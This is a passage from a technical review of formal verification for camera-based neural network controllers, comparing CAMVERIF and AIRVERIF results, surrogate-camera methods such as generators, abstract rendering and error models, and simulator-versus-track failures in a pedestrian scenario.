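| Trees | 9,987 | 6.5 m | 9 | 17 of 27 | 39 min |
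| Pine trees | 11,091 | 6.5 m | 9 | 18 of 27 | 1 h 4 min |
| Warehouse 1 | 8,844 | 10.5 m | 73 | 45 of 219 | 1 h 11 min |
| Warehouse 2 | 8,334 | 10.5 m | 185 | 74 of 555 | 9 h 53 min |
| Warehouse 3 | 23,556 | 10.5 m | 214 | 90 of 642 | 16 h 42 min |
| Warehouse 4 | 29,496 | 10.5 m | 216 | 84 of 648 | 21 h 39 min |
| Warehouse 5 | 50,376 | 10.5 m | 218 | 81 of 654 | 35 h 37 min |
| Street map 1 | 68,400 | 10.5 m | 403 | 0 of 1,209 | 82 h 25 min |
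| Street map 2 | 95,850 | 10.5 m | 397 | 5 of 1,191 | 76 h 25 min |

In the buildings scene, AIRVERIF spent more than nine hours on the initial region and found only 22 of its image-invariant regions. CAMVERIF computed the interval image for the same region in three minutes and finished the whole analysis in 48 minutes.

The number of edges explains only part of the running time. Warehouse 2 has slightly fewer edges than Warehouse 1 but took eight times as long, because the network's possible commands branched more often. Ruling out branches early is therefore important. Habeeb and colleagues report that interval images ruled out 35.63% of branches on average, but the share across all branches in their published results is only about 14%, because the difficult scenes have the most branches.

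On the first street map, CAMVERIF's interval images did not rule out any of the three commands in any region, and still no region touched an obstacle. No sequence of commands could therefore have caused a collision within 10.5 m. A drone that chose commands at random would have been just as safe, so the proof provides no information about the neural network. An engineer could have reached the same verdict without rendering any images, by checking the space that the drone can reach under any commands. The second street map is almost the same case, since the interval images ruled out only five branches.

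The count of 403 regions is also surprisingly low. At the step length used in the small scenes, the flight takes about 12 steps, and three branches at every step would produce more than 250,000 regions. The paper doesn't explain the difference. CAMVERIF may merge regions that coincide. Every command is a fixed shift, so left followed by right ends in the same place as right followed by left.

The warehouse results are more informative because the images there did exclude some of the robot's possible paths. But none of the scenes in the table led to even a spurious collision, so the runs didn't test the tracing and cutting described above.

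The paper also says that CAMVERIF can detect unsafe trajectories in scenes with tens of thousands of edges, but its experiments contain no example of this. CAMVERIF found collisions in seven cases, and the largest of those scenes had 313 edges. Six of the seven took less than two minutes each. There is no evidence yet that CAMVERIF would find crashes in a detailed scene faster than simulation would.

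AIRVERIF, the older tool, is often the better choice for small scenes. In the 15 cases that both tools finished, AIRVERIF was more than 20% faster in eight and CAMVERIF in three, according to the published times. This is less favourable to CAMVERIF than the paper's summary. In one scene with 39 edges, AIRVERIF took about two minutes to complete a proof and CAMVERIF took more than three hours. CAMVERIF found three spurious collisions in that scene and had to examine 240 smaller pieces to rule them out.

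### Safe from one centimetre, unsafe from three

In that scene with 39 edges, both tools proved the 1 cm cube safe. AIRVERIF hung on the 3 cm cube, but CAMVERIF found a real collision from it after 63 minutes.

Both results can be true because the larger cube has 27 times the volume, and some of the added starting positions lead to a crash. But a "safe" verdict doesn't show whether an unsafe start lies a centimetre or two away. The proof for the small cube is therefore of little use if an operator can't place the drone to within a centimetre, or if the drone can't measure its own position that precisely.

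The same applies during the flight. The modelled drone moves exactly as commanded, so a region that starts 1 cm wide is still no more than 1 cm wide when it reaches the target. A gust that pushes a real drone 2 cm sideways moves it outside every region the proof covers. To allow for wind, the tool would have to enlarge the region after each step, which would widen the colour ranges and leave more commands possible.

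It would be more useful to know how large the cube can get before the verdict changes. CAMVERIF could search for that size by repeating the analysis with cubes of different sizes. At one to three hours per cube, this would be slow even for a scene with 39 edges.

### A correct algorithm that runs out of time

Under the same assumption of constant forward progress, Habeeb and colleagues prove that CAMVERIF, like AIRVERIF, always stops and returns "safe" exactly when every trajectory from the initial region is safe. The proof depends on the fallback to image-invariant regions, which settles any collision that interval images can't, but in a detailed scene that step may never finish in practice.

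The researchers moved the target to 25.5 m in five of the large scenes and ran CAMVERIF on each for 20 hours without reaching a verdict. For the pine trees, a 6.5 m flight had required nine regions and about an hour. With the target roughly four times as far away, CAMVERIF explored 117 regions and examined 513 smaller pieces to rule out two spurious collisions, without finishing. According to the paper, CAMVERIF could prove all the paper's scenes safe given enough time, but for these five the theorem guarantees only a verdict, which might be "unsafe".

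The theorem also assumes that alpha-beta-CROWN resolves every query. In principle it can, by splitting cases until each neuron is either on or off, but the number of cases may be enormous. If it runs out of time, a tool can still treat the command as possible. A "safe" verdict then remains valid, but the tool may be unable to rule out some spurious collisions.

CAMVERIF's choice of verifier still looks sound, since alpha-beta-CROWN won the latest yearly competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second. However, the report describes neural network verification as an open problem.

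Image size alone is no longer the main obstacle. The drone's network takes 7,203 numbers as input. One of the competition's image classifiers takes 9,408, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per question, and another takes about 150,000 and has 138 million parameters, with a limit of about 20 minutes. But a typical competition question is whether slight changes to one picture can alter the network's output. In an interval image, a pixel at the edge of an object can take any value from 0 to 255, so far more neurons may switch between on and off.

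Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verifiers use exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. If two commands have almost the same score, the drone's computer may choose the one that the verifier ruled out. The competition makes its results repeatable by fixing the version of the software that runs the networks, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on such details.

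A proof of safety also requires more trust than a reported crash. An engineer can check a collision reported by CAMVERIF by simulating that one flight, but to accept a "safe" result, they have to trust that the renderer, the constraint solver and the network verifier are all free of serious bugs. For a similar reason, the competition treats the two kinds of answer differently. When tools disagree, a claimed violation counts only if the tool can supply an input that reproduces it. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10.

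### Turning cameras and moving objects

CAMVERIF's camera always faces the same way, and nothing else in the scene moves. Habeeb and colleagues named camera rotation and moving objects as future work, and other groups have since made progress on each.

*Abstract Rendering* bounds the images of scenes made of soft-edged coloured blobs, and can handle a camera that turns. Its method keeps each pixel's colour as a linear function of the camera's position and angles for as long as possible, then converts it to a range. *Abstract Rendering* compares this method with interval images on two of CAMVERIF's scenes, at 49 by 49 pixels. The measure is the average gap between a pixel's lowest and highest colour, where zero means that only one colour is possible and 1.73 means that any colour is.

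| Scene | Camera may shift by | *Abstract Rendering* | Gap | Interval images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 1 cm | 125 s | 0.07 | 222 s | 0.05 |
| Pine trees | 2 cm | 124 s | 0.24 | 251 s | 0.05 |
| Street map | 1 cm | 105 s | 0.11 | 26 min | 0.11 |
| Street map | 3 cm | 111 s | 0.32 | 29 min | 0.14 |

The new method is much faster on the street map, but its ranges widen more quickly as the camera moves further. The developers suggest dividing large shifts into smaller ones. Covering the 3 cm shift with 27 shifts of 1 cm, at 105 seconds each, would take about 47 minutes. That is longer than the interval image took, though a coarser division might be enough. The scenes also weren't quite identical, because the developers had rebuilt them from blobs by training on rendered pictures. A proof about the rebuilt street therefore doesn't automatically hold for the original triangles.

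Real scenes are harder to check. For a garden reconstructed from photographs, the method computed a gap of 1.10 for a sideways shift of 5 cm, while sampled images suggested a true gap of about 0.08. In another scene, long, thin blobs caused part of the looseness, and retraining the scene to avoid them tightened the ranges considerably. The method can also move objects. When two trees could shift by up to a metre in one test, the computed ranges covered both their new positions and whatever they hid or revealed.

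A later version of *Abstract Rendering* passes these images on to neural networks. In one experiment, a camera circled an aeroplane while a classifier tried to recognise it. The researchers divided the circle into 62,832 steps of about 0.006 degrees and proved that the classifier was right throughout 74.5% of them. Sampling found no mistakes in 96.0% of the steps. The classifier is probably right in many of the steps that passed sampling but weren't proved, but their bounds are too loose to show it. For a truck, the two figures were 31.9% and 71.8%.

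Analysing the aeroplane took 19 hours, or about three minutes per degree. A car changing lanes may turn by several degrees while its position also changes, and the analysis would have to cover every combination of angle and position. The method has so far checked only single images, and its developers leave testing vehicles that act on those images to future work.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) analyzed controllers in closed loop, with objects that move independently. They divide the image into parts, each with a mask that marks its pixels, and describe how each part moves when the state changes. In Acrobot, a standard control problem with two linked arms, the first arm rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates and shifts with the end of the first. The method computes linear bounds on every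 pixel for a range of arm angles, layers the parts, and passes the result through the controller and the equations of motion.

This produces an over-approximation of the states at the next step, and repeating the procedure does the same for later steps. Bounding the pixels for Acrobot took about 26 seconds with colour images of 100 by 100 pixels. The computed sets remained useful for several steps but grew looser with time, and the controller trained on the sharpest Acrobot images had the loosest bounds. All three test problems were simple, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

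Representing traffic would take more than shifting, rotating and resizing a flat picture. Those operations can imitate a car seen from behind as it gets closer, but they can't show the car's side when it turns at a junction.

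## What can be checked when the camera has no exact formula?

CAMVERIF can bound a camera's images because its scenes consist of coloured triangles and its camera follows a short list of rules. A driving simulator such as CARLA adds textures, shadows and reflections, and nobody has a rendering formula for a camera on a real road. Researchers therefore replace the camera with something simpler and analyse that. The substitute may be a neural network that draws images, a set of cut-out pictures, a 3-D reconstruction made from photographs, or a description of perception errors. A proof then covers the substitute, and its value for the original camera depends on how closely the substitute matches it.

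### A network that draws the camera's images

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to generate the images an aircraft's camera would record. The aircraft was the simulated Cessna at Grant County airport that Chakraborty and Bansal later analysed, but its state had only two numbers, the sideways distance from the centreline and the heading. The network took these and two random numbers as input. The random numbers represented anything the state doesn't determine, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

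Two networks were trained together as a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). The generator learns to produce an image for a given state that the discriminator will classify as real, and the discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. The training data were 10,000 simulator images, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the researchers joined the two into one network. To analyze the controller alone, an engineer would have to specify which of all possible 128-pixel images look like a runway. The joined network has only four inputs, and an engineer can easily give a range for each.

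Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted random numbers. They used these bounds in the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could enter next. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position if its initial heading error is reasonably small. With heading errors of up to 10 degrees, it settles near the centreline within 16 seconds.

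These results hold for the images the generator can produce, and a poor generator can leave out important ones. The researchers' first generator was too complicated for the verifier, so they tried two ways of training a simpler one. One of these produced only images of the runway between centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered any image with a dash.

To detect such gaps, the researchers computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could draw for the same state. A distance of 1 equals one pixel changing from white to black. For the generator they chose, the worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. This check is useful for comparing generators, but a small difference in pixels can still change the steering. It also can't detect problems with images missing from the training set.

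The generator can also produce images that no camera would record. Extreme values of the random numbers produced visible artefacts, so the researchers cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. The analysis also lets the random numbers change freely at every step, so a dash may appear and disappear in ways it never would from a moving aircraft. Including these unrealistic cases makes the proof harder but does not invalidate it.

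### Two sources of looseness

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) found that the cell method loses precision in two places.

Overestimation can arise within a single step. Suppose a vehicle is 1 to 2 m to the right of a line, and its controller always moves it back by half its distance. After the step, it will be 0.5 to 1 m away. An analysis that bounds the correction separately, at 0.5 to 1 m, can pair the smallest distance with the largest correction and the largest distance with the smallest correction. It therefore gives a range of 0 to 1.5 m, which is three times as wide as the true range. Cai and colleagues analyse the image generator, the controller and the motion together, so the calculation keeps track of which correction belongs to which distance.

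The second loss comes from rounding. After each step, the method replaces the computed set with all the grid cells it touches. Cai and colleagues chain two or three complete control cycles into one network and round only at the end.

The set of states where the taxiing aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells with the original method to 383 with the first improvement and 240 with both. The last reduction required analysing two cycles at once, which took 3,955 machine hours, compared with 51 for one cycle.

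They then applied the method to a car braking for a stopped vehicle, with images of 32 by 32 pixels. A grid of 10,000 cells covered gaps up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s. Simulations identified the cells with at least one unsafe start, and the analysis tried to prove the others safe:

| Control cycles per second | Cycles analysed together | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
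| 20 | 1 | 3,463 | 0 | 6,537 |
| 20 | 2 | 3,463 | 384 | 6,153 |
| 20 | 3 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

The zero in the first row is due to rounding. Each cell is 0.6 m long, and a car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 cm in a twentieth of a second. But a car at the near edge of its cell crosses into the next one, and the analysis then assumes it could be anywhere in that cell. Repeating this lets an almost stationary car reach the obstacle, one cell per cycle.

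At a lower control rate, the car moves further between roundings, so the analysis can prove more cells safe even though the car drives slightly worse. The proof for a car controlled at 10 cycles per second doesn't apply to one controlled at 20, but an engineer could choose to build the car with the lower rate.

The generator in this test takes four random noise values from a standard normal distribution, but the analysis considered only values from −0.01 to 0.01 for each. All four fall in that range in about four of every billion draws. The proof therefore covers little more than one image for each distance.

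Cai and colleagues also analysed a controller with transformer layers, which no earlier closed-loop reachability analysis had included. At 10 cycles per second, the method proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8% undecided. The work took about 3,600 machine hours, or five months on a single machine.

### The Deterministic World Model

If the noise range has to be this narrow, the generator may not need noise at all. Geng and colleagues removed it in their Deterministic World Model, a network that generates exactly one image for each state. Across a range of states, the images therefore vary only because the states differ.

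A few state variables can't determine every detail of a 96 by 96 image, so the training concentrates on the details that affect the controller. For each training image, the researchers cover one small patch at a time and record how much the controller's action changes. Covering the rear of a stopped car might change the brake command from 0.8 to 0.3, while covering a patch of sky changes nothing. Each pixel gets a weight w based on the average change from the patches that covered it. The network then learns to minimise

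average of w (Î − I)² over all pixels + λ (C(Î) − C(I))²

where I is the camera's image, Î the generated one and C the controller. The first term penalises errors in important pixels. The second penalises any difference between the actions that the two images produce, and λ sets its importance.

If λ is too large, the generator can match this particular controller's responses while its images no longer resemble the camera's. Geng and colleagues used λ = 0.1. When they raised it from 0 to 100, the image error grew by a factor of 2.8 to 10.8, depending on the system, while the actions hardly improved beyond λ = 1.

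They compared the model with a cGAN on four systems. In the braking test, CARLA supplied the images, and a simple equation described the car's motion. The middle column shows the noise-free model trained without the action term:

| Braking test | cGAN with noise | No noise, no action term | Deterministic World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared image error | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Action error | 0.123 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
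| Trajectory deviation | 5.26% ± 1.14 | 5.28% ± 1.35 | 4.45% ± 1.27 |

The brake command runs from 0 to 1, so the cGAN's average error is about an eighth of full braking, and the new model's is a fortieth. The new model achieves almost all of this improvement even without the action term. The action term helped far more on another system, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, cutting the action error from 0.248 to 0.018.

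The trajectories improved much less than the actions, and the spreads overlap. In a separate test with the same λ of 0.1, the deviation was 3.65%, so two measurements of the same design differ by about as much as the two generators do. With λ = 1, the deviation fell to 1.92% with little loss of image quality, which suggests that 0.1 wasn't the best choice for braking.

The new model's clearest advantage over the cGAN is that its analysis produces narrower robustness intervals. With the same verifier and starting regions, the intervals were 3.8 times narrower on the braking system and 1.9 to 69 times narrower across all four systems. The largest factor came from CartPole, a standard problem in which a cart balances a pole. These factors depend partly on how much noise the researchers allowed the cGAN, which was ±0.05 for braking and ±0.8 for the other systems.

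Leaving out the noise also removes the random numbers that were meant to represent variation the state doesn't capture. With only one image per state, the model can't represent the same state in two kinds of weather. An engineer could include dusk by adding the height of the sun to the state, but this would add a dimension to the search.

### Fast bounds or tight bounds

Geng and colleagues ran four verifiers on the same ten braking regions. All four compute bounds for the generator and controller together, and each run lasts 20 steps of 0.1 seconds.

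| Verifier | Average width of robustness interval | Time per region |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.96 m | 0.13 s |
| LiRPA | 0.62 m | 1.85 s |
| CROWN | 0.23 m | 98 s |
| StarV | 0.21 m | 149 s |

LiRPA and CROWN both use linear bounds. CROWN propagates them backward from every neuron, including those in the large image layer, while this version of LiRPA avoids most of that computation.

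LiRPA can analyse about 50 small regions in the time CROWN takes for one larger one. Smaller regions produce less varied images and therefore tighter bounds, so Geng and colleagues chose LiRPA and divided the starting region into many cells. But speed alone isn't enough. On CartPole, more than 130,000 calls using interval arithmetic didn't settle any part of the starting region.

### Choosing where to cut

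The starting region for the full braking test covered gaps of 6 to 8 m, speeds of 6 to 6.4 m/s, and ranges of brake strength and base deceleration. Halving a cell in all four dimensions produces 16 new cells, and most of the cuts may be useless, so Geng and colleagues use simulations of the surrogate to choose one dimension to halve at a time.

1. They simulate 1,000 runs and fit a statistical model that predicts the robustness of any start.
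2. If the prediction changes sign within an undecided cell, they treat the cell as mixed and cut it in the direction in which the predicted robustness varies most. This should separate the safe starts from the unsafe ones.
3. They treat every other undecided cell as loose. For each direction, they imagine cutting the cell in half, simulate one run from the centre of each half, and add up the differences between the two runs' actions. They cut in the direction with the largest total.

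Suppose a cut across the gap gives two runs whose brake commands differ by 0.02 at each step, and a cut across the brake strength gives two that differ by 0.05. Over 20 steps the differences add up to 0.4 and 1.0, so the method cuts across the brake strength. Brake strength isn't visible in any image, but it changes where the car will be in later ones. A rule that uses only the current image would never make this cut.

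The simulations guide only the order and direction of the cuts. Every verdict comes from the bounds, so a poor prediction wastes time but can't produce a false proof about the surrogate.

Each method had 800 seconds. On CartPole, the new rule left 8.2% of the region undecided, compared with 17.9% for the next best rule, which always cuts the widest side. On the braking system, it left 55.6% undecided, even though the region was fairly small and the run lasted only two seconds. The best alternative left 61.0%, and plain bisection left 87.2%.

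### What a proof about the surrogate covers

When this method marks a cell as safe, it proves that the surrogate loop (the generator, the controller and the equation of motion) is safe. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, the proof does not cover the same controller with CARLA's camera.

One further fact would be enough to transfer the proof. Suppose that at every step, the gap in the simulator differs from the gap in the surrogate by at most δ. Then, for the braking requirement,

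robustness in the simulator ≥ robustness in the surrogate − δ.

If the analysis guarantees a robustness of 0.3 m and δ is 0.2 m, the car in the simulator is also safe. But the published deviation of 4.45% can't be used as δ, because δ must be an upper limit and 4.45% is an average over 20 runs. If the gap ranged over 10 m, 4.45% would be 0.445 m, which is more than the 0.3 m robustness.

The comparison runs in the braking test didn't use a live camera either. At each step, the researchers used the CARLA image recorded at the distance closest to the current one. They left setting a statistical limit on the deviation to future work.

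### Moving each object separately

The object-wise method of Estornell and colleagues avoids a learned generator by layering the objects with an explicit formula. For a single object in front of a background, each pixel is

α × (object's colour) + (1 − α) ×

where α is 1 if the object covers the pixel, 0 if it doesn't, and in between at the edge. If the uncertain angle of a white arm lets α range from 0.2 to 0.7 over a black background, the pixel's brightness also ranges from 0.2 to 0.7. With several objects, each layer hides part of those behind it.

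A tool called DeepG computes the linear bounds on every object's colours and α, and a modified version of CROWN handles the layers and the controller. The researchers use both because CROWN alone gives very loose bounds for rotated images and needs too much memory.

The time grows more slowly than the number of pixels. Going from 10 by 10 to 100 by 100 multiplies the pixels by 100, but the time to bound an image rose by a factor of 36 for a pendulum, 7 for CartPole and 11 for the two-armed Acrobot.

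The result contains every reachable state, provided that the simulator draws its images this way. This guarantee is stronger than one that relies on a trained generator, but it requires a scene that engineers can divide into objects whose movements they know. The published tests cover only those three simple control tasks.

### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

The scenes of soft-edged blobs, or Gaussian splats, in *Abstract Rendering*, can be much more realistic. Software can reconstruct a real place from photographs by adjusting the blobs until their rendered images match. Such a scene can contain hundreds of thousands of blobs. Unlike a real street, it has an exact rendering procedure:

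1. Express each blob's position and shape relative to the camera.
2. Project it onto the image.
3. Compute its opacity at each pixel, which is highest at the blob's centre and fades outwards.
4. Blend the blobs from front to back.

If c is a blob's colour and a its opacity at the pixel, the blended colour is

sum over all blobs i of c(i) × a(i) × product of (1 − a(j)) over all blobs j in front of i.

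The method replaces the fixed camera with a range of positions and angles and carries linear bounds through these steps. The last two are the most difficult.

Blending depends on the order of the blobs from front to back. Suppose the camera's uncertain position puts blob A 9 to 11 m away and blob B, always exactly 1 m behind it, 10 to 12 m away. The ranges overlap, so they don't determine which blob is in front. If both are white, with opacities of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, the pixel's brightness is always 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A procedure that allows either blob in either place may count the same one twice and get anything from 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. *Abstract Rendering* instead subtracts the depths of each pair of blobs. The camera's position cancels, so the difference is always 1 m and A is always in front.

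Opacity is hard to bound because its formula divides by a measure of the blob's width. If the squared width lies between 1.00 and 1.01, its inverse hardly varies, but if it lies between 0.01 and 0.02, the inverse can be anything from 50 to 100. In two dimensions, the width becomes a matrix, which the method inverts using a Taylor series around the middle of the range. This replaces most of the division with addition and multiplication. In one example, it narrowed the bounds from 1.22 to 0.70, close to the 0.66 that sampling suggested. Long, thin blobs also loosen the bounds at this step, because their matrices are close to having no inverse.

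The tool has handled scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. Dividing the camera's range into smaller parts tightens the bounds but takes longer. For a boulevard of pine trees and a camera range of 10 m to either side, using 100 parts took 48 minutes and gave an average colour gap of 0.47. Using 200 parts reduced the gap to 0.41 but took 82 minutes. Sampled images had a gap of 0.18.

The version of *Abstract Rendering* presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 also covers neural radiance fields (NeRFs). A NeRF stores the scene in a neural network that gives the colour and opacity at any point, and the renderer samples points along the line of sight of each pixel. These points always come in the same order, so the method can blend them one by one from the back:

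colour ← a × c + (1 − a) × colour.

Each opacity enters the calculation only once, which keeps the bounds tight. In an example with five points, the bounds were 0.826 to 0.926. The usual formula gave 0.780 to 1.029, and samples ranged from 0.831 to 0.922. For a real garden with a camera shift of 0.5 m, the colour gap was 0.37 with a NeRF, 0.53 with blobs and 0.34 in samples. The abstract mentions an over-approximation error of up to 3%, but many of the published gaps are much larger than those in samples.

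Besides the classifier tests described earlier, the researchers checked a network that estimates position and one that detects objects. They divided the camera's range into small intervals and counted those in which the network was always right:

| Task and scene | Right in all samples | Proved right | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate an aeroplane, blobs | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6 h |
| Locate a truck, blobs | 37.6% | 22.2% | 5 h 11 min |
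| Locate a truck, NeRF | 75.1% | 70.0% | 53 min |
| Detect an aeroplane, blobs | 81.5% | 51.4% | 7 h |
| Detect a truck, blobs | 47.2% | 42.4% | 6 h 7 min |

A position estimate counts as "right" if its error is within 20%. Lin and colleagues had to assume a limit of this kind for TaxiNet, without proving it, when they left camera images out of their analysis. Combining the two steps could produce a closed-loop proof for a reconstructed scene. But the limit would have to hold wherever the vehicle might go, and here sampling alone found errors in at least a quarter of the intervals.

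The reconstruction is the weakest part of this approach. A blob scene looks realistic from viewpoints close to the photographs, but nothing limits its errors from other viewpoints, and it shows the place only as it looked when photographed. The developers explicitly assume that the reconstruction is accurate. They also bound each pixel separately, as interval images do.

### Replacing perception by its errors

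The remaining methods treat the camera and the perception network as one unit that receives the true state and outputs an estimate. They describe how far off that estimate may be, without drawing any images.

Lin and colleagues used the same error limit everywhere. *Verifying Controllers With Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a more flexible method, which uses the safety requirement, recorded data and an analysis of the control software to work out a set of acceptable estimates for each part of the state space.

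In a simple version of lane keeping, the controller moves the car sideways to where perception estimates the lane's centre to be. If the car is really 0.5 m to the right of the centre, any estimate that puts it between 0 and 1 m to the right leaves it no further from the centre than before. If the car is 0.05 m to the right, the estimate must be between 0 and 0.1 m. Because this condition tolerates large perception errors near the edge of the lane but hardly any near the middle, a sensible requirement would let the car drift a little when it is near the middle.

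The proof then shows that the car is safe as long as every estimate lies in its set. Testing is needed to check whether the real network meets this condition. The researchers measure the share of images for which it does, which they call the precision. They applied the method to a lane-keeping vehicle and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, and examined how lighting, road surface and plant type affected the precision.

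At a precision of 97%, only about 0.2% of drives with 200 images would stay within the sets throughout if the errors were independent. Most of the misses would be harmless, but the proof doesn't identify which ones.

#### From error sets to error rates

In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues addressed this by computing the probability of a failure, again for a taxiing aircraft. They divided the aircraft's possible positions into a few classes and counted how often the network confused one class with another. The resulting table, a confusion matrix, gives the probability of each estimate for each true position. Combining these probabilities with a model of the aircraft's motion produces a Markov chain, a model that jumps between states at random. A model checker can then compute the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the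 taxiway.

Suppose an aircraft is at the left edge. In 100 test images from there, the network answered "left" 90 times, "centre" 8 times and "right" twice. "Left" makes the aircraft steer back to safety, "centre" keeps it at the edge, and "right" makes it steer off. The probability that it leaves before it gets back is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%.

However, two errors in 100 images are weak evidence, because the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 7%. If "centre" stays at 8%, that range would put the result between about 0.3% and 7.6%. The researchers therefore compute confidence intervals as well as single estimates. They also add a check during operation that rejects suspicious inputs, which makes errors rarer.

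The calculation assumes that every image has an independent chance of error, which is doubtful for a camera. When TaxiNet followed a painted strip instead of the centreline, it kept doing so image after image. A Markov chain with the same average error rate would assign an extremely low probability to such a long series of mistakes.

An error rate measured on one set of images also may not hold for another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with models that give a range for each probability. The proof covers every combination of values within those ranges. The method then uses data from a new environment to estimate how likely the network's error rates there are to fall within the ranges.

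In the example, the proof guarantees that the probability of leaving the taxiway is at most 7.6% if the network's error rate is at most 7%. But if the network is wrong in 9 of 100 images taken in fog, the chance that its true error rate there is below 7% is only about one in six, assuming all rates were equally likely beforehand. The engineer could extend the proof to error rates of up to 16%, but the maximum probability of leaving the taxiway would then rise to about 17%. Peper and colleagues tested the approach on an artificial example and on the task of driving a car up a hill, but not on traffic.

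### Choosing a substitute

| Substitute | A proof covers | Tested on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with noise | All images it draws within the chosen noise range | Taxiing, braking | 51 to 3,955 machine hours for taxiing |
| Deterministic World Model | One generated image per state | Braking, three control tasks | About 2 s per braking region, thousands of regions |
| Separate objects | All images composed from the given objects | Three control tasks | Up to 26 s per image |
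| Blobs or NeRF | All images of the reconstruction within the camera's range | Real and simulated places, single images only | Minutes to many hours |
| Error sets | All estimates within the sets | Lane keeping, crop rows | Labelled test images |
| Error rates | All rates within the ranges, with independent errors | Taxiing, a hill-climbing car | Labelled images from every new environment |

The methods that handle the most realistic scenes have the weakest results about driving. *Abstract Rendering* can bound images of a real garden, but it has not yet been used to analyse how a vehicle drives, partly because it is slow. It took over 100 seconds to bound a single 49 by 49 pixel image of a street, whereas the Deterministic World Model needs about two seconds for a whole braking manoeuvre of 20 images.

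Error models can use images from any source, including a real camera, and the size of the images doesn't affect the proof. But they don't identify which images cause a failure, whereas a generator or a reconstruction produces a picture that an engineer can inspect.

A mismatch between the surrogate and the simulator matters much less for falsification than for a proof, because an engineer can check a cell marked as unsafe by simulating a run from it with the original camera. FReaK checks the failures of its learned models in much the same way. Katz and colleagues suggested using generators to find failures but tested theirs only on safety proofs.

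## Do failures found in simulation also happen on a real vehicle?

An engineer can check a crash found with a surrogate camera by running the original simulator, but checking a crash found in the simulator takes a real vehicle. A failure in the simulator may not happen on the vehicle, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls a false alarm. The vehicle may also fail where the simulator showed no failure, which the paper calls false confidence.

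In a false alarm, the car crashes in simulation but not on the road. Engineers waste time looking for the cause and may make the software worse by fixing a fault it never had.

The opposite error is false confidence, where the simulated car is safe but the real one crashes. A search that finds no crash can cause this error. A proof that the simulated car is safe can do more harm because it covers every starting state in the initial region. That gives engineers a reason to stop looking for failures, so they may first learn of the mistake from an accident.

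### From 1,294 simulated runs to 23 real ones

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured both errors on a full-size car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car, a 2018 Lincoln MKZ Hybrid, had a lidar, three cameras and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 cm. It ran Apollo 3.5, driving software whose neural networks detect obstacles in the lidar data. The team built a digital copy of the site's streets from lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs, so that the same software could drive there in the LGSVL simulator.

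In the test scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. Three numbers varied: the delay before the pedestrian sets off, the distance walked before the pause, and the length of the pause. The safety requirement was

G (distance > 2.5 m)

with the distance measured from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre and each side is 0.95 m from it. A violation can therefore be a collision, or a pedestrian passing the side of the car with more than a metre to spare.

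VerifAI drew 1,294 test cases from a Scenic program, and about 2% of them were unsafe. The researchers plotted the results and picked seven cases to run on the track. F1 and F2 were unsafe in simulation, M1 to M3 were safe but close to unsafe cases, and S1 and S2 had only safe cases around them. Another group of unsafe cases had long delays and was too hard to reproduce with the track equipment.

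On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. The platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so someone started a timer when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. About eight people took half a day to set up and another half day to do around 25 runs.

| Test case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe on the track |
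|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

In one of the F1 runs, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood in the road, and finally hit it.

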